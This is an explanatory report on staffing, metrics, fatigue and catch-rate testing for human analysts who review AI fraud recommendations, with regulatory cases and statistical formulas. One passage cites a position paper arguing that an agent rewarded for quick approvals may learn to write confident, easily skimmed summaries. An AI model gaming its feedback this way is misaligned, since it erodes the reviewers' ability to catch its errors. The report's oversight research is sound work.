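Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had over 100,000 unreviewed alerts by late 2021. According to the law firm White & Case's summary of the order, *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, NYDFS attributed the backlog at least partly to understaffing and a failure to predict or manage the rising number of alerts. US law required the company to report suspicious activity within 30 days of detecting it. Because of the backlog, it filed reports months after discovering the activity, in some cases more than six months.

 

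Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to clear the alerts. McDermott's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement with Coinbase for Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Deficiencies* reports that the company did not monitor who attended training and had no system for auditing the contractors' work. In March 2022 its own checks found problems with some of the contractors, and it brought in an audit firm. The auditors reported in July that more than half of the about 73,000 alerts three contractors had cleared failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled, according to BakerHostetler's *US Crypto Exchange Consents To $100M DFS Settlement For AML Compliance Failures* (2023).

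Willkie's *AML failings result in $100 million settlement for Coinbase* (2023) notes that thousands of alerts then needed a second review, so the rushed reviews added to the workload. Anyone watching only the number of open alerts that spring would have thought the plan was succeeding. The failure rates probably overstate how badly the contractors did as a group, because Coinbase ordered the audit after finding problems with particular contractors. Poor training and supervision also contributed, so it is unclear from this case how much of the damage came from haste.

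The alert backlog at Block, which owns the payment app Cash App, grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to the NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025). If that growth took two years, about 200 more alerts arrived each day than analysts cleared. NYDFS found that Block had failed to predict how its growing customer base would affect alert numbers and staffing. Block's new monitoring tools also generated more alerts. A fraud team that installs a more sensitive AI faces the same risk unless it first works out how the extra alerts will affect its utilisation.

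Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to report the activity. Between February 2021 and September 2022, investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert, 10 days after the recommendation was due. Block filed reports an average of 129 days after the alert, and some took over a year. Block agreed to pay $40 million over these and other failings.

### Internal targets and legal deadlines

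Block's 60 days was an internal target, which the company could change. The 30 days for reporting suspicious activity is a legal deadline, and a company that misses it has broken the law even if its staffing plan was reasonable. The 60 days started with the alert, while the 30 days start when the company detects suspicious activity. A team that doesn't record both events can meet its own target and still miss the legal deadline.

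Under the current rules of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, a bank may legally hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 minutes at night before it must pay or refuse. The bank cannot reverse a payment once it has gone through, and the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims in 2025.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulator of this system. It sends suspicious payments to a small team of analysts, and any payment they have not decided in time goes through. The researchers matched the simulated payments and recoveries to central bank statistics, but they had no such data on analysts. They assumed that the median review would take six minutes and that analysts would stop between 50% and 85% of the frauds they reviewed, depending on the type of fraud.

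With six analysts' hours spread evenly across the day, 52% of alerts expired without a decision. Scheduling the same total hours to match when payments arrived reduced that to 2%.

The researchers also compared two rules for choosing which payments to review. The fixed rule used constant thresholds and blocked the highest-scoring payments without review. The queue-aware rule sent fewer payments to analysts as the queue grew. The table gives averages from ten simulated runs in which staffing matched arrivals.

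| Analysts | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Victims' money lost, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule | Victims' money lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule lost much less money than the queue-aware rule. With three, the two rules were about equal. With four, the queue-aware rule seemed to do better, but ten further runs did not confirm this.

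There were enough alerts to keep about five analysts busy, so three should have had time for roughly 60% of them. Under the fixed rule, they decided only 23% in time. A likely reason is that they took cases in order of arrival. Once the queue is long, analysts who do this are always working on the cases closest to expiry, and some cases expire before the analysts finish reading them.

The exact percentages depend on the assumed review times and accuracy, so a bank should not use them to plan its staffing. The simulated analysts are also just as accurate when the queue is long as when it is short. If real analysts hurried, fewer alerts would expire, but they would probably miss more fraud in the alerts they reviewed.

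### Measures that reveal old cases

The usual measure of a review queue is the share of decided cases that analysts decided on time. This share can stay at 100% while the backlog grows, because it leaves out undecided cases. Suppose the invented team can decide 686 of its 720 daily cases and always takes the newest first. Every decision is on time, but 34 cases a day are left over. After 20 working days, the score is still 100% and the backlog is 680 cases, almost a full day's work.

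The measure also discourages a team from catching up on old cases. Each one counts as late on the day an analyst decides it, so the score falls when the team starts to clear them.

A better measure is the share of arriving cases that are decided by their deadline. Of Monday's 720 cases, 686 (95%) were decided in time, and the other 34 count as missed even if someone decides them later. The manager should also see how many open cases are past their deadline and how old the oldest are. The average age of open cases is not enough, because a surge of new cases will lower it while the old ones keep ageing.

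Even these figures can mislead if a team can remove cases without deciding them. A separate order that the CFPB issued against Block in January 2025 did concern fraud. It describes a US rule that gives a company ten business days to investigate a customer's report of an unauthorised transfer. The company can take up to 45 days, but it must generally credit the customer with the disputed amount in the meantime. Block took longer than ten business days and failed to provide the required credit in at least 153,866 claims about card payments.

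The CFPB also found that Block sent bulk messages asking customers whether their old problems were still unresolved, although it had done nothing to resolve them. Each message cleared a case from the queue. Other messages closed the case outright, and the customer had to open a new one and repeat the same facts. Block settled without admitting or denying the findings. A team can keep such practices from hiding delays by linking every reopened case to the original and measuring its age from the customer's first report.

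Delay also matters more in some cases than in others. If 20 of the invented team's 720 daily cases are large payments with a high chance of fraud, and ten of those are the only late cases, the team still decides 98.6% of its cases on time. A manager would notice the problem only by measuring delay separately for each level of risk. It also helps to separate held payments from those that have already gone through, because delaying a decision on a held payment keeps an honest customer waiting, while delaying one on a completed payment gives a thief time to move the money.

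Expired cases need their own category in the log. When time runs out, the system pays or refuses automatically, without an analyst having judged the case. If the log records that outcome as an accepted recommendation, the override rate falls as the queue gets longer, and analysts appear to agree with the AI about cases they never opened.

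## How tiredness and monotony affect speed and accuracy

Analysts can become slower or less accurate even when the queue is short and nobody is rushing them. Managers tend to call this fatigue, but the word covers at least four processes. Analysts can lose attention during a long stretch of similar work, tire after a day of decisions, learn to ignore alerts after repeated false alarms, or lose skill when an AI does most of the investigating. A break may restore an analyst's attention but will not restore a skill that has gone unused for a year.

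| Process | Likely to build up over | Most plausible remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Minutes or hours | A break or more engaging work | Strong, but mostly from laboratories |
| Tiredness from decisions | A shift | Rest | Disputed |
| Habituation to false alarms | Weeks or months | Fewer false alarms | Mostly analysts' own accounts |
| Loss of skill | Months or years | Practice without the AI | Little direct evidence |

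Almost all of this evidence comes from work other than fraud review. A fraud team can use it to decide what to look for, but not to predict how large an effect to expect.

### Attention that fades during a watch

In 1948 the psychologist Mackworth found that people noticed fewer brief signals the longer they watched for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that people usually respond more slowly as well. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe a long debate over how much of the fall in detections comes from lower sensitivity (d′) and how much from a stricter criterion (c).

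Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is disputed. The traditional explanation is that attention draws on a limited supply that runs down. Other researchers think that people gradually lose control over their attention and their minds wander, or that they keep weighing whether the task is still worth the effort. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe two recent studies in which greater motivation or interest reduced the decline, which is hard to explain if the supply has simply run out. Giving bored analysts a reason to care about the work may therefore help them more than a rest would.

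Occasional feedback can also help. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task with 900 trials. The standardised drop in sensitivity was 0.40 among people who received periodic reports on their performance and 1.09 among those who did not.

That task gave people a new item about every 1.2 seconds. Fraud analysts may spend several minutes on a case, reading records and phoning customers, so their attention may well fade more slowly. The laboratory results are probably more relevant when an AI agent has investigated the case and the analyst only has to approve its recommendation.

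### Tiredness from a day of decisions

According to the theory of decision fatigue, hard decisions take effort, and tired people choose whichever option is easiest. For a fraud analyst, that would usually be accepting the AI's recommendation.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) looked for this pattern at a large bank. Companies that struggled to repay a loan could ask the bank to restructure it on easier terms. In March 2016, an algorithm settled about 65,000 simple requests and credit officers decided the rest. The study covers 26,501 decisions by the 30 full-time officers, who each handled an average of 46 a day. They approved only 40%, so the researchers treated rejection as the default.

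After adjusting for the officer and the known risks of each loan, the researchers estimated that a typical request had a 36.3% chance of approval before 11:00. The chance was 3 to 4 percentage points lower between 11:00 and 14:00, recovered by 15:00, and fell again after 17:00. If the officers had decided every request as they did before 11:00, they would have approved an estimated 569 more. Because customers repaid more often after an approval, the bank would have recovered about 32 more loans that month, worth $509,023.

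That cost estimate is fragile. It comes to about $16,000 per extra loan repaid, while the median balance was $3,570, so much of the total probably depends on a few large loans. It also assumes that approval caused the higher repayment. Officers may instead have recognised which customers were more likely to repay, using information missing from the data.

The pattern over the day is more convincing. The bank's system assigned requests in essentially random order, and repayment varied little with the hour of the decision, so harder cases at midday probably do not explain the pattern. But the log did not record breaks, so the study cannot show that lunch caused the recovery.

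*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test at a Swedish medical advice line. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift and nurses starting an afternoon shift took calls from the same pool of patients. The morning nurses had already worked an average of 6.5 hours, and the afternoon nurses 0.6 hours.

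The researchers expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent and to give their own most common rating more often. They found no meaningful difference in either, including when they compared calls before and after breaks. In each of the four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

A simpler comparison by time of day would have seemed to show fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00 and 19.3% at around 18:00, probably in part because people call about different problems at different hours. Differences in the work could also affect the results of other studies. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 financial forecasts, in which analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many, but those may also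 have been days with a lot of difficult news.

Andersson and colleagues' results are evidence against a large decision fatigue effect that appears in every kind of work. The study measured which ratings nurses gave, not whether they were right, so it does not show that tired nurses were just as accurate. A fraud team should test for decision fatigue rather than assume that afternoon decisions are worse.

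### Habituation to false alarms

Ignoring an alert is an understandable habit when the last hundred of its type were false. Security teams, which watch computer networks for attacks, have an extreme version of this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. By comparison, about one order in seven in the online merchant's review band was fraudulent.

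Ndichu and colleagues describe security analysts who suppress whole categories of alerts or skim them by severity. But their evidence that a stream of false alarms makes analysts less accurate is mainly the analysts' own impressions.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked 52 volunteers, recruited mainly through computing mailing lists, an IT security office and university courses, to judge 50 simulated alerts about suspicious logins. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. Their escalations were also correct less often, with a median of 33% compared with 80%.

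The second result is less bad than it sounds, because the share of correct escalations falls when more alerts are false, even if people's judgement stays the same. Someone who escalates 78% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms will be correct in 80% of their escalations if half the alerts are false, but in only 39% if 86% are false. These figures are close to the averages in the experiment (80% and 42%), and overall accuracy was almost identical in the two groups, at 75% and 76%. The experiment therefore shows that people lose time to false alarms, but not that false alarms make them worse at judging alerts. It also lasted under an hour, which is too short to reveal a habit that builds up over months.

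Some security staff now worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, who feared that relying on language models would make them miss real attacks. The paper also mentions an earlier study in which security staff did not see false alarms as a main problem and complained instead about their managers' focus on metrics.

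### When AI errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. If analysts behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves.

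*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised effect of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists showed much the same pattern as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

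Demanding more evidence can be sensible. If wrong recommendations are rare, one that looks doubtful is more likely to be correct after all. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is:

c = ln[(1 − e)/e] / d′

The table applies this formula to the invented team, with d′ staying at 2.97.

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
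| Wrong recommendations a day | 72 | 7 |
| Best criterion (c) | 0.74 | 1.55 |
| Catch rate (h) | 77% | 48% |
| Wrong-override rate (f) | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted a day | 16 | 4 |

The analysts here are making as few mistakes as possible, even though their 48% catch rate looks like carelessness. They accept fewer wrong recommendations in total, although each wrong one is more than twice as likely to get through. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs four times as much as overturning a correct one, the best catch rate at a 1% AI error rate is 66%. A team that cares most about a few very large losses should therefore ask analysts to object on weaker evidence in those cases.

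In these studies, people searched images, so the results may not carry over to fraud cases. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the right answer after every image. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way, including milder examples in a category as it became rarer. Fraud analysts get feedback late and only on some cases, so as AI errors become rarer, analysts might either object less often or start objecting to recommendations they would once have accepted.

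### Losing the skill to disagree

An analyst who has read AI summaries for a year may no longer remember which records to check when a summary looks wrong, and new recruits may never have learned. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of problem an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that reviewing an agent's work requires critical thinking and knowledge of the job, and that both weaken when the agent does most of the job. Hurried approvals could then make the agent worse too. If its developers treat every approval as a success, the agent will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

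This is a position paper, not an experiment, and its evidence comes from other tasks. For example, it cites an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about fraud review. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that checking a search result is much easier than following an agent's multi-step plan as it runs, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.

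Banks seem more worried about staff deferring to AI than about staff losing skills. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported by Crosman, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety, while 21% named a skills gap. The two could easily be connected, because an analyst who can no longer investigate a case alone has little choice but to defer to the AI.

### What a change in handling time means

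Handling time, the time an analyst spends on a case, is easy to record but hard to interpret. An analyst who slows down may be tired, may have harder cases or may be taking more care. One who speeds up may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading the cases. Layman and Roden's volunteers decided faster as the experiment went on, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to learning or tiredness.

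Andersson and colleagues did not predict how fatigue would affect the length of calls, because a tired nurse might shorten a call by asking fewer questions or lengthen it by needing more time to take in each answer. They found that calls were longer just before a break than just after one, but shorter among nurses near the end of a shift than among those who had just started. Both differences were very small.

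Average handling time also falls when there is less to override, because overriding takes longer than accepting. If the AI improves and the invented team's override rate drops from 10% to 5%, the average falls from 6 minutes to 5.5, although nobody is working faster.

### A fair test for tiredness

The Swedish study is a good model for a fraud team. Suppose half the invented team starts at 07:00 and the other half at 12:00, and the two halves swap every week. From 13:00 to 15:00, the system randomly assigns cases from the same queue to both groups. Over several weeks, the manager can compare each analyst's work early and late in a shift, at the same time of day and on similar cases. The manager can also compare the half-hours before and after breaks to see whether a short rest makes a difference.

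Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in decision quality as accuracy at the start of a shift minus accuracy after t hours. For fraud review, measuring the catch rate and the wrong-override rate separately is more useful. The table shows four invented results, each with the early-shift figure followed by the late-shift figure.

| Minutes per case | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Most likely explanation |
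|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 5 | 82% → 82% | 2% → 2% | Analysts have got into their stride |
| 6 → 5 | 82% → 60% | 2% → 1% | Analysts are approving cases with less reading |
| 6 → 7 | 82% → 87% | 2% → 2% | Analysts are taking more care |
| 6 → 7 | 82% → 70% | 2% → 5% | Analysts are tired |

Handling time alone would not separate the first result from the second, or the third from the fourth.

Measuring accuracy takes many cases. The manager needs about 195 wrong recommendations from early in shifts and another 195 from late in shifts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 82% to 70%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, that means carefully rechecking about 3,900 cases, or roughly a month of work from those two afternoon hours. Seeded cases, which are wrong recommendations planted in the queue, would greatly reduce that number because each one tests the catch rate.

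The log also has to record when an analyst opens a case, closes it and takes a break. Baer and Schnall had only the times of completed decisions, so their measure of time per case included breaks and other work, and one gap between decisions lasted 359 minutes. The manager should choose the hours, cases and measures before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find a decline by chance.

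### When measurement becomes surveillance

A log detailed enough to detect tiredness can also show how long each analyst spends away from the desk. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review times and override rates, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers may later use the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, an analyst who knows that quick approvals attract attention can leave a case open while doing something else, which makes the review look careful in the log.

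An employer can limit the harm by telling analysts what it records and why, deleting the detailed log after the analysis, and keeping the results out of decisions about pay and discipline. The comparison needs individual records, and replacing names with codes offers little protection in a team of ten, because anyone with the rota can work out who was on shift. It would be safer for someone outside the analysts' line of management to run the analysis and report only the team's average change, which is all the manager needs.

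### What rest, rotation and varied work can change

Evidence that breaks make case review more accurate is limited. Baer and Schnall recommend short rests but did not test them, and the Swedish nurses made similar decisions before and after breaks. Analysts still need breaks for their health and comfort, but managers have little reason to expect an extra ten-minute break to raise the catch rate.

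Rotation is also mostly untested. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Crosman quotes a consultant who recommends rotating AI reviews among teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes. Both ideas are reasonable, given the evidence that interest slows the decline in attention, but neither source measured the results.

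Many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these failures and reports a more successful method. Students searching for a rare letter found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets. The benefit was largely confined to targets that resembled the extra ones, so seeded cases might keep fraud analysts alert mainly to the kinds of AI error that those cases contain.

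More engaging work may help in other ways. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes four small workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted to discuss cases with colleagues. The study recorded their experiences but not their accuracy. A fraud team could try giving analysts more of the difficult cases and time to discuss them.

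Practising without the AI is the most direct way for analysts to avoid losing skill, but it uses spare capacity. Suppose each of the invented team's ten analysts investigates four cases a day from the original records, spending 15 minutes on each instead of six. This adds six hours of work a day across the team, which raises its utilisation from 90% to 97.5% and the mean wait from 4 minutes to about 24. If each analyst investigated only one case a day this way, the mean wait would be between five and six minutes, and each would still investigate about 20 cases a month without the AI.

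## Testing whether analysts catch AI errors

A team can measure its catch rate only on cases where it knows the right answer. Ordinary work provides few of these because labels arrive late and only for selected cases. The team therefore has to create its own evidence, and each method has a different weakness.

| Test | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Catch rate (h) and wrong-override rate (f) | Planted errors may not resemble real ones |
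| Blind second review | AI error rate (e), h and f | The second reviewer can also be wrong |
| Random audit of all events | e, plus the AI's error rate on cases it settles alone | Errors are rare, so the sample must be large |

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such tests with checklists. A checklist can confirm that analysts are trained and can override the AI, but not that they notice its mistakes. Tests cost more and require people who know how to design studies. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example, whether to do so after each change to the AI or the staff.

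### Planting cases with known answers

A fraud team could run a seeded test like this:

1. Collect closed cases whose outcome is certain, some with a wrong AI recommendation and some with a correct one.
2. Copy each file as it stood when the AI made its recommendation, then change the names and dates.
3. Disconnect the copies from the systems that move money, freeze accounts or contact customers.
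4. Add the copies to the normal queue at random times and record what analysts decide.
5. Tell the analysts afterwards, and keep the copies out of performance figures and the AI's training data.

The share of wrong recommendations that analysts override estimates h, and the share of correct ones they override estimates f. The test can't estimate e, because the team chose how many wrong recommendations to plant.

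The test needs correct recommendations as well as planted errors, because otherwise an analyst who overrode everything would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) describes a test of how well people work with AI that includes true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors. A fraud team could similarly include odd-looking orders that the AI was right to approve.

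Planting an error in an AI agent's written rationale takes some care. When Peh and colleagues told a language model to say something false about the test materials, it refused, and sometimes explained why, which gave the test away. They now use code to insert errors after the model writes its draft. In a fraud case, the rationale also has to support the wrong recommendation. If someone changes "block" to "approve" but leaves a paragraph about a stolen card, any analyst who reads it will notice. Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing the test commercially, and so far they have tried it mainly on simulated candidates.

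Past AI mistakes make more realistic seeded cases than invented ones, but a team's collection of them will include few cases where the AI wrongly recommended blocking a legitimate transaction. The team may need audits to find enough of those cases to plant.

Planting errors in live cases could harm customers. If a team changed a correct recommendation on a $5,000 payment from "block" to "approve" and the analyst accepted it, the payment would go to a thief. Testing on a copy of the case that is disconnected from live payments avoids this, but an analyst who has doubts may want to phone the customer. The system should then reveal the test and record that the analyst was about to check.

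The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting anomalies, but only where they neither affect individuals nor impair the operators' work.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used a similar test, called threat image projection (TIP), for more than two decades. Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that screeners get little practice at finding them, and managers get little evidence of whether screeners would find them. TIP inserts a stored X-ray image of a threat into the scan of a passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce TIP. When a screener raises the alarm, the system immediately shows whether the threat was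 a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added these images to 2.9% of bag scans, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them. The researchers compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at detecting the projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

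Projected threats were useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how many real threats a screener would find. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats.

One likely reason is that some projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

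Analysts can also recognize seeded fraud cases, perhaps because the account histories all stop on the same date. Before using the cases, a team could mix 20 of them with 80 real ones and ask a few people outside the test to pick out the 20. If they do better than chance, the seeded cases need to be made more realistic.

Familiarity with the test cases is harder to prevent. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores rose over four years, either because they had become better at finding threats or because they had learned the images. The researchers recommend replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%, because the test then does little to distinguish better screeners from weaker ones. In their fraud experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues avoided the problem by never showing analysts a transaction they had seen before.

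The airport's records also omitted how often screeners raised false alarms. They showed how many projected threats each screener found, so in the terms used for fraud review, they gave h but not f.

### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose the invented team plants 50 wrong recommendations and its analysts override 35 of them. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but another 50 cases would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

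[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If analysts catch 35 of 50 errors, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%, so they could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to more than two-fifths of the AI's errors.

Comparing two periods takes many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from h₁ to h₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about this many planted errors in each period:

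n = 7.84 · [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

Distinguishing a 70% catch rate from an 80% catch rate takes about 290 planted wrong recommendations in each period. If the team plants ten a day, each period has to last 29 working days.

A perfect score on a few planted errors is weak evidence that an analyst rarely misses them. An analyst who catches all five could still have a miss rate of up to 45%, according to a calculation that Peh and colleagues use. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the analyst would have to catch 29 out of 29.

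Estimating the wrong-override rate also takes a large sample because the rate is usually low. If analysts override 2 of 100 correct recommendations, the 95% interval for f is about 0.6% to 7%. For the invented team, that means 4 to 45 wrong overrides a day.

Individual analysts are harder still to assess. Buser and colleagues needed between 93 and 189 projections per screener, depending on the half-year, to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. For decisions that affect a person, such as compulsory retraining, they advise at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 projections. If the invented team plants ten wrong recommendations a day, each of its ten analysts sees about one, so each would need five months to see even 100. A small team should therefore use seeded cases to assess the team as a whole.

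Seeded cases also take up working time. Suppose the team plants ten wrong and ten correct recommendations a day, and accepting one takes 5 minutes while overriding one takes 15. At their usual catch rate, analysts would spend about three hours a day on these cases. Utilisation would rise from 90% to about 94%, and the mean wait would rise from 4 minutes to about 8.

### When the planted errors are the wrong kind

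If the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's real ones, the test will overstate how many real errors analysts catch, however large the sample. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues described earlier, people caught 82% of mistyped digits but only 31% of errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. If fraud analysts caught obvious and subtle errors at those same rates, a test with 80% obvious errors would show a catch rate of 72%. If the AI's real errors were half obvious and half subtle, the true rate would be about 57%.

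The team can correct for this by calculating a catch rate for each type of error and weighting it by how common that type is in real work. The team needs random audits to learn how common each type is.

Tests should treat missing information as a separate category of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. Human analysts may not share this weakness, but a fraud team should test for it because an AI agent can easily leave out the one record that would change the decision. The team should also try to avoid two problems with Litvak's benchmark. Nobody knows how closely its errors match those in real papers, and it did not count false alarms.

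Because of the prevalence effect, planting errors can raise the catch rate. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, planting ten errors a day would increase the number the invented team sees from seven to 17, and analysts might do better during the test than usual. Airports want this effect, and a fraud team may want it too, but the team would have to keep planting errors to keep the benefit.

### A second review without the first answer

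Blind second review uses real cases, so nobody has to invent errors. The manager draws a random sample of reviewed cases, including ones where the analyst accepted the AI's recommendation. A second reviewer gets each file as it stood at the time of the first review, without the analyst's decision or the AI's recommendation, score or rationale. The reviewer investigates from the original records and decides. The manager then compares that decision with the analyst's decision and the AI's recommendation.

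Treating the second reviewer's answer as correct gives estimates of e, h and f, but even a very good reviewer's mistakes can distort them. The table shows what the invented team would measure in a very large sample if the second reviewer were right 95% of the time and made mistakes independently of the AI and the first analyst.

| | True rate | One blind reviewer | With a third reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
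| AI error rate (e) | 10% | 14% | 9.3% |
| Catch rate (h) | 82% | 56% | 80% |
| Wrong-override rate (f) | 2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

The measured catch rate falls most because correct recommendations are so common. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer would mistakenly mark 45 of the 900 correct recommendations as wrong. The first analyst had rightly accepted nearly all of those 45, and each acceptance would count as a missed error. If the AI were wrong in only 2% of cases, the same reviewer's mistakes would make an 82% catch rate look like 24%.

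The last column adds a third reviewer, equally accurate and also blind, who checks only the 14% of sampled cases in which the second reviewer disagreed with the AI. The AI's recommendation counts as wrong only if the second and third reviewers both disagree with it.

A third reviewer helps much less if everyone makes the same mistake, as they might with the missing postcodes described earlier. The team should therefore get new evidence for some of the sample, for instance by phoning the customer.

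A team can measure how much its experts disagree by giving several of them the same cases, as Jesus and colleagues did with part of their sample at the online merchant. The simple percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two reviewers who each marked 10% of recommendations as wrong at random would still agree on 82% of cases.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that pairs of experts judged whether 568 comments from human peer reviewers of scientific papers were correct. The experts agreed on 84.7% of the comments, but their kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the same judgements. A fraud team would learn more from measuring how often a second reviewer confirms that a recommendation is wrong, because its estimate of h depends on those cases.

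### Auditing cases chosen at random

Seeded cases and second reviews usually cover only the cases that analysts see. At the online merchant, the system decided about 85% of transactions by score alone. A random audit can include those transactions, so it can find fraud that the AI approved and legitimate orders that it blocked.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, illustrates why this is worthwhile. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 met it if staff also carried out ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27, so the ordinary reviews helped less.

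Every recommendation needs a known chance of being selected for audit, but the chances need not be equal. Suppose the invented team audits 50 overridden recommendations and 50 accepted ones. On average, it would find that the AI was wrong in 41 of the first group and one of the second. Because the team accepts nine times as many recommendations as it overrides, the one missed error counts as nine. The catch rate is therefore 41 out of 50, or 82%. Without this weighting, it would appear to be 41 out of 42, or 98%.

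That estimate depends heavily on the single missed error. Because it is uncertain how many accepted recommendations are wrong, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 96%. The team would need to audit many more accepted cases to narrow the range.

If the audit samples reviewed cases with equal probability, finding 50 natural errors takes about 500 cases when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 2,500 when it is wrong 2% of the time. Those 50 errors would give an estimate of h no more precise than 50 seeded ones. At 15 minutes per case, the two audits would take 125 and 625 hours. The hypothetical team has only about eight spare hours a day, so the smaller audit would use all of its spare time for more than three weeks, and the larger one for almost 16.

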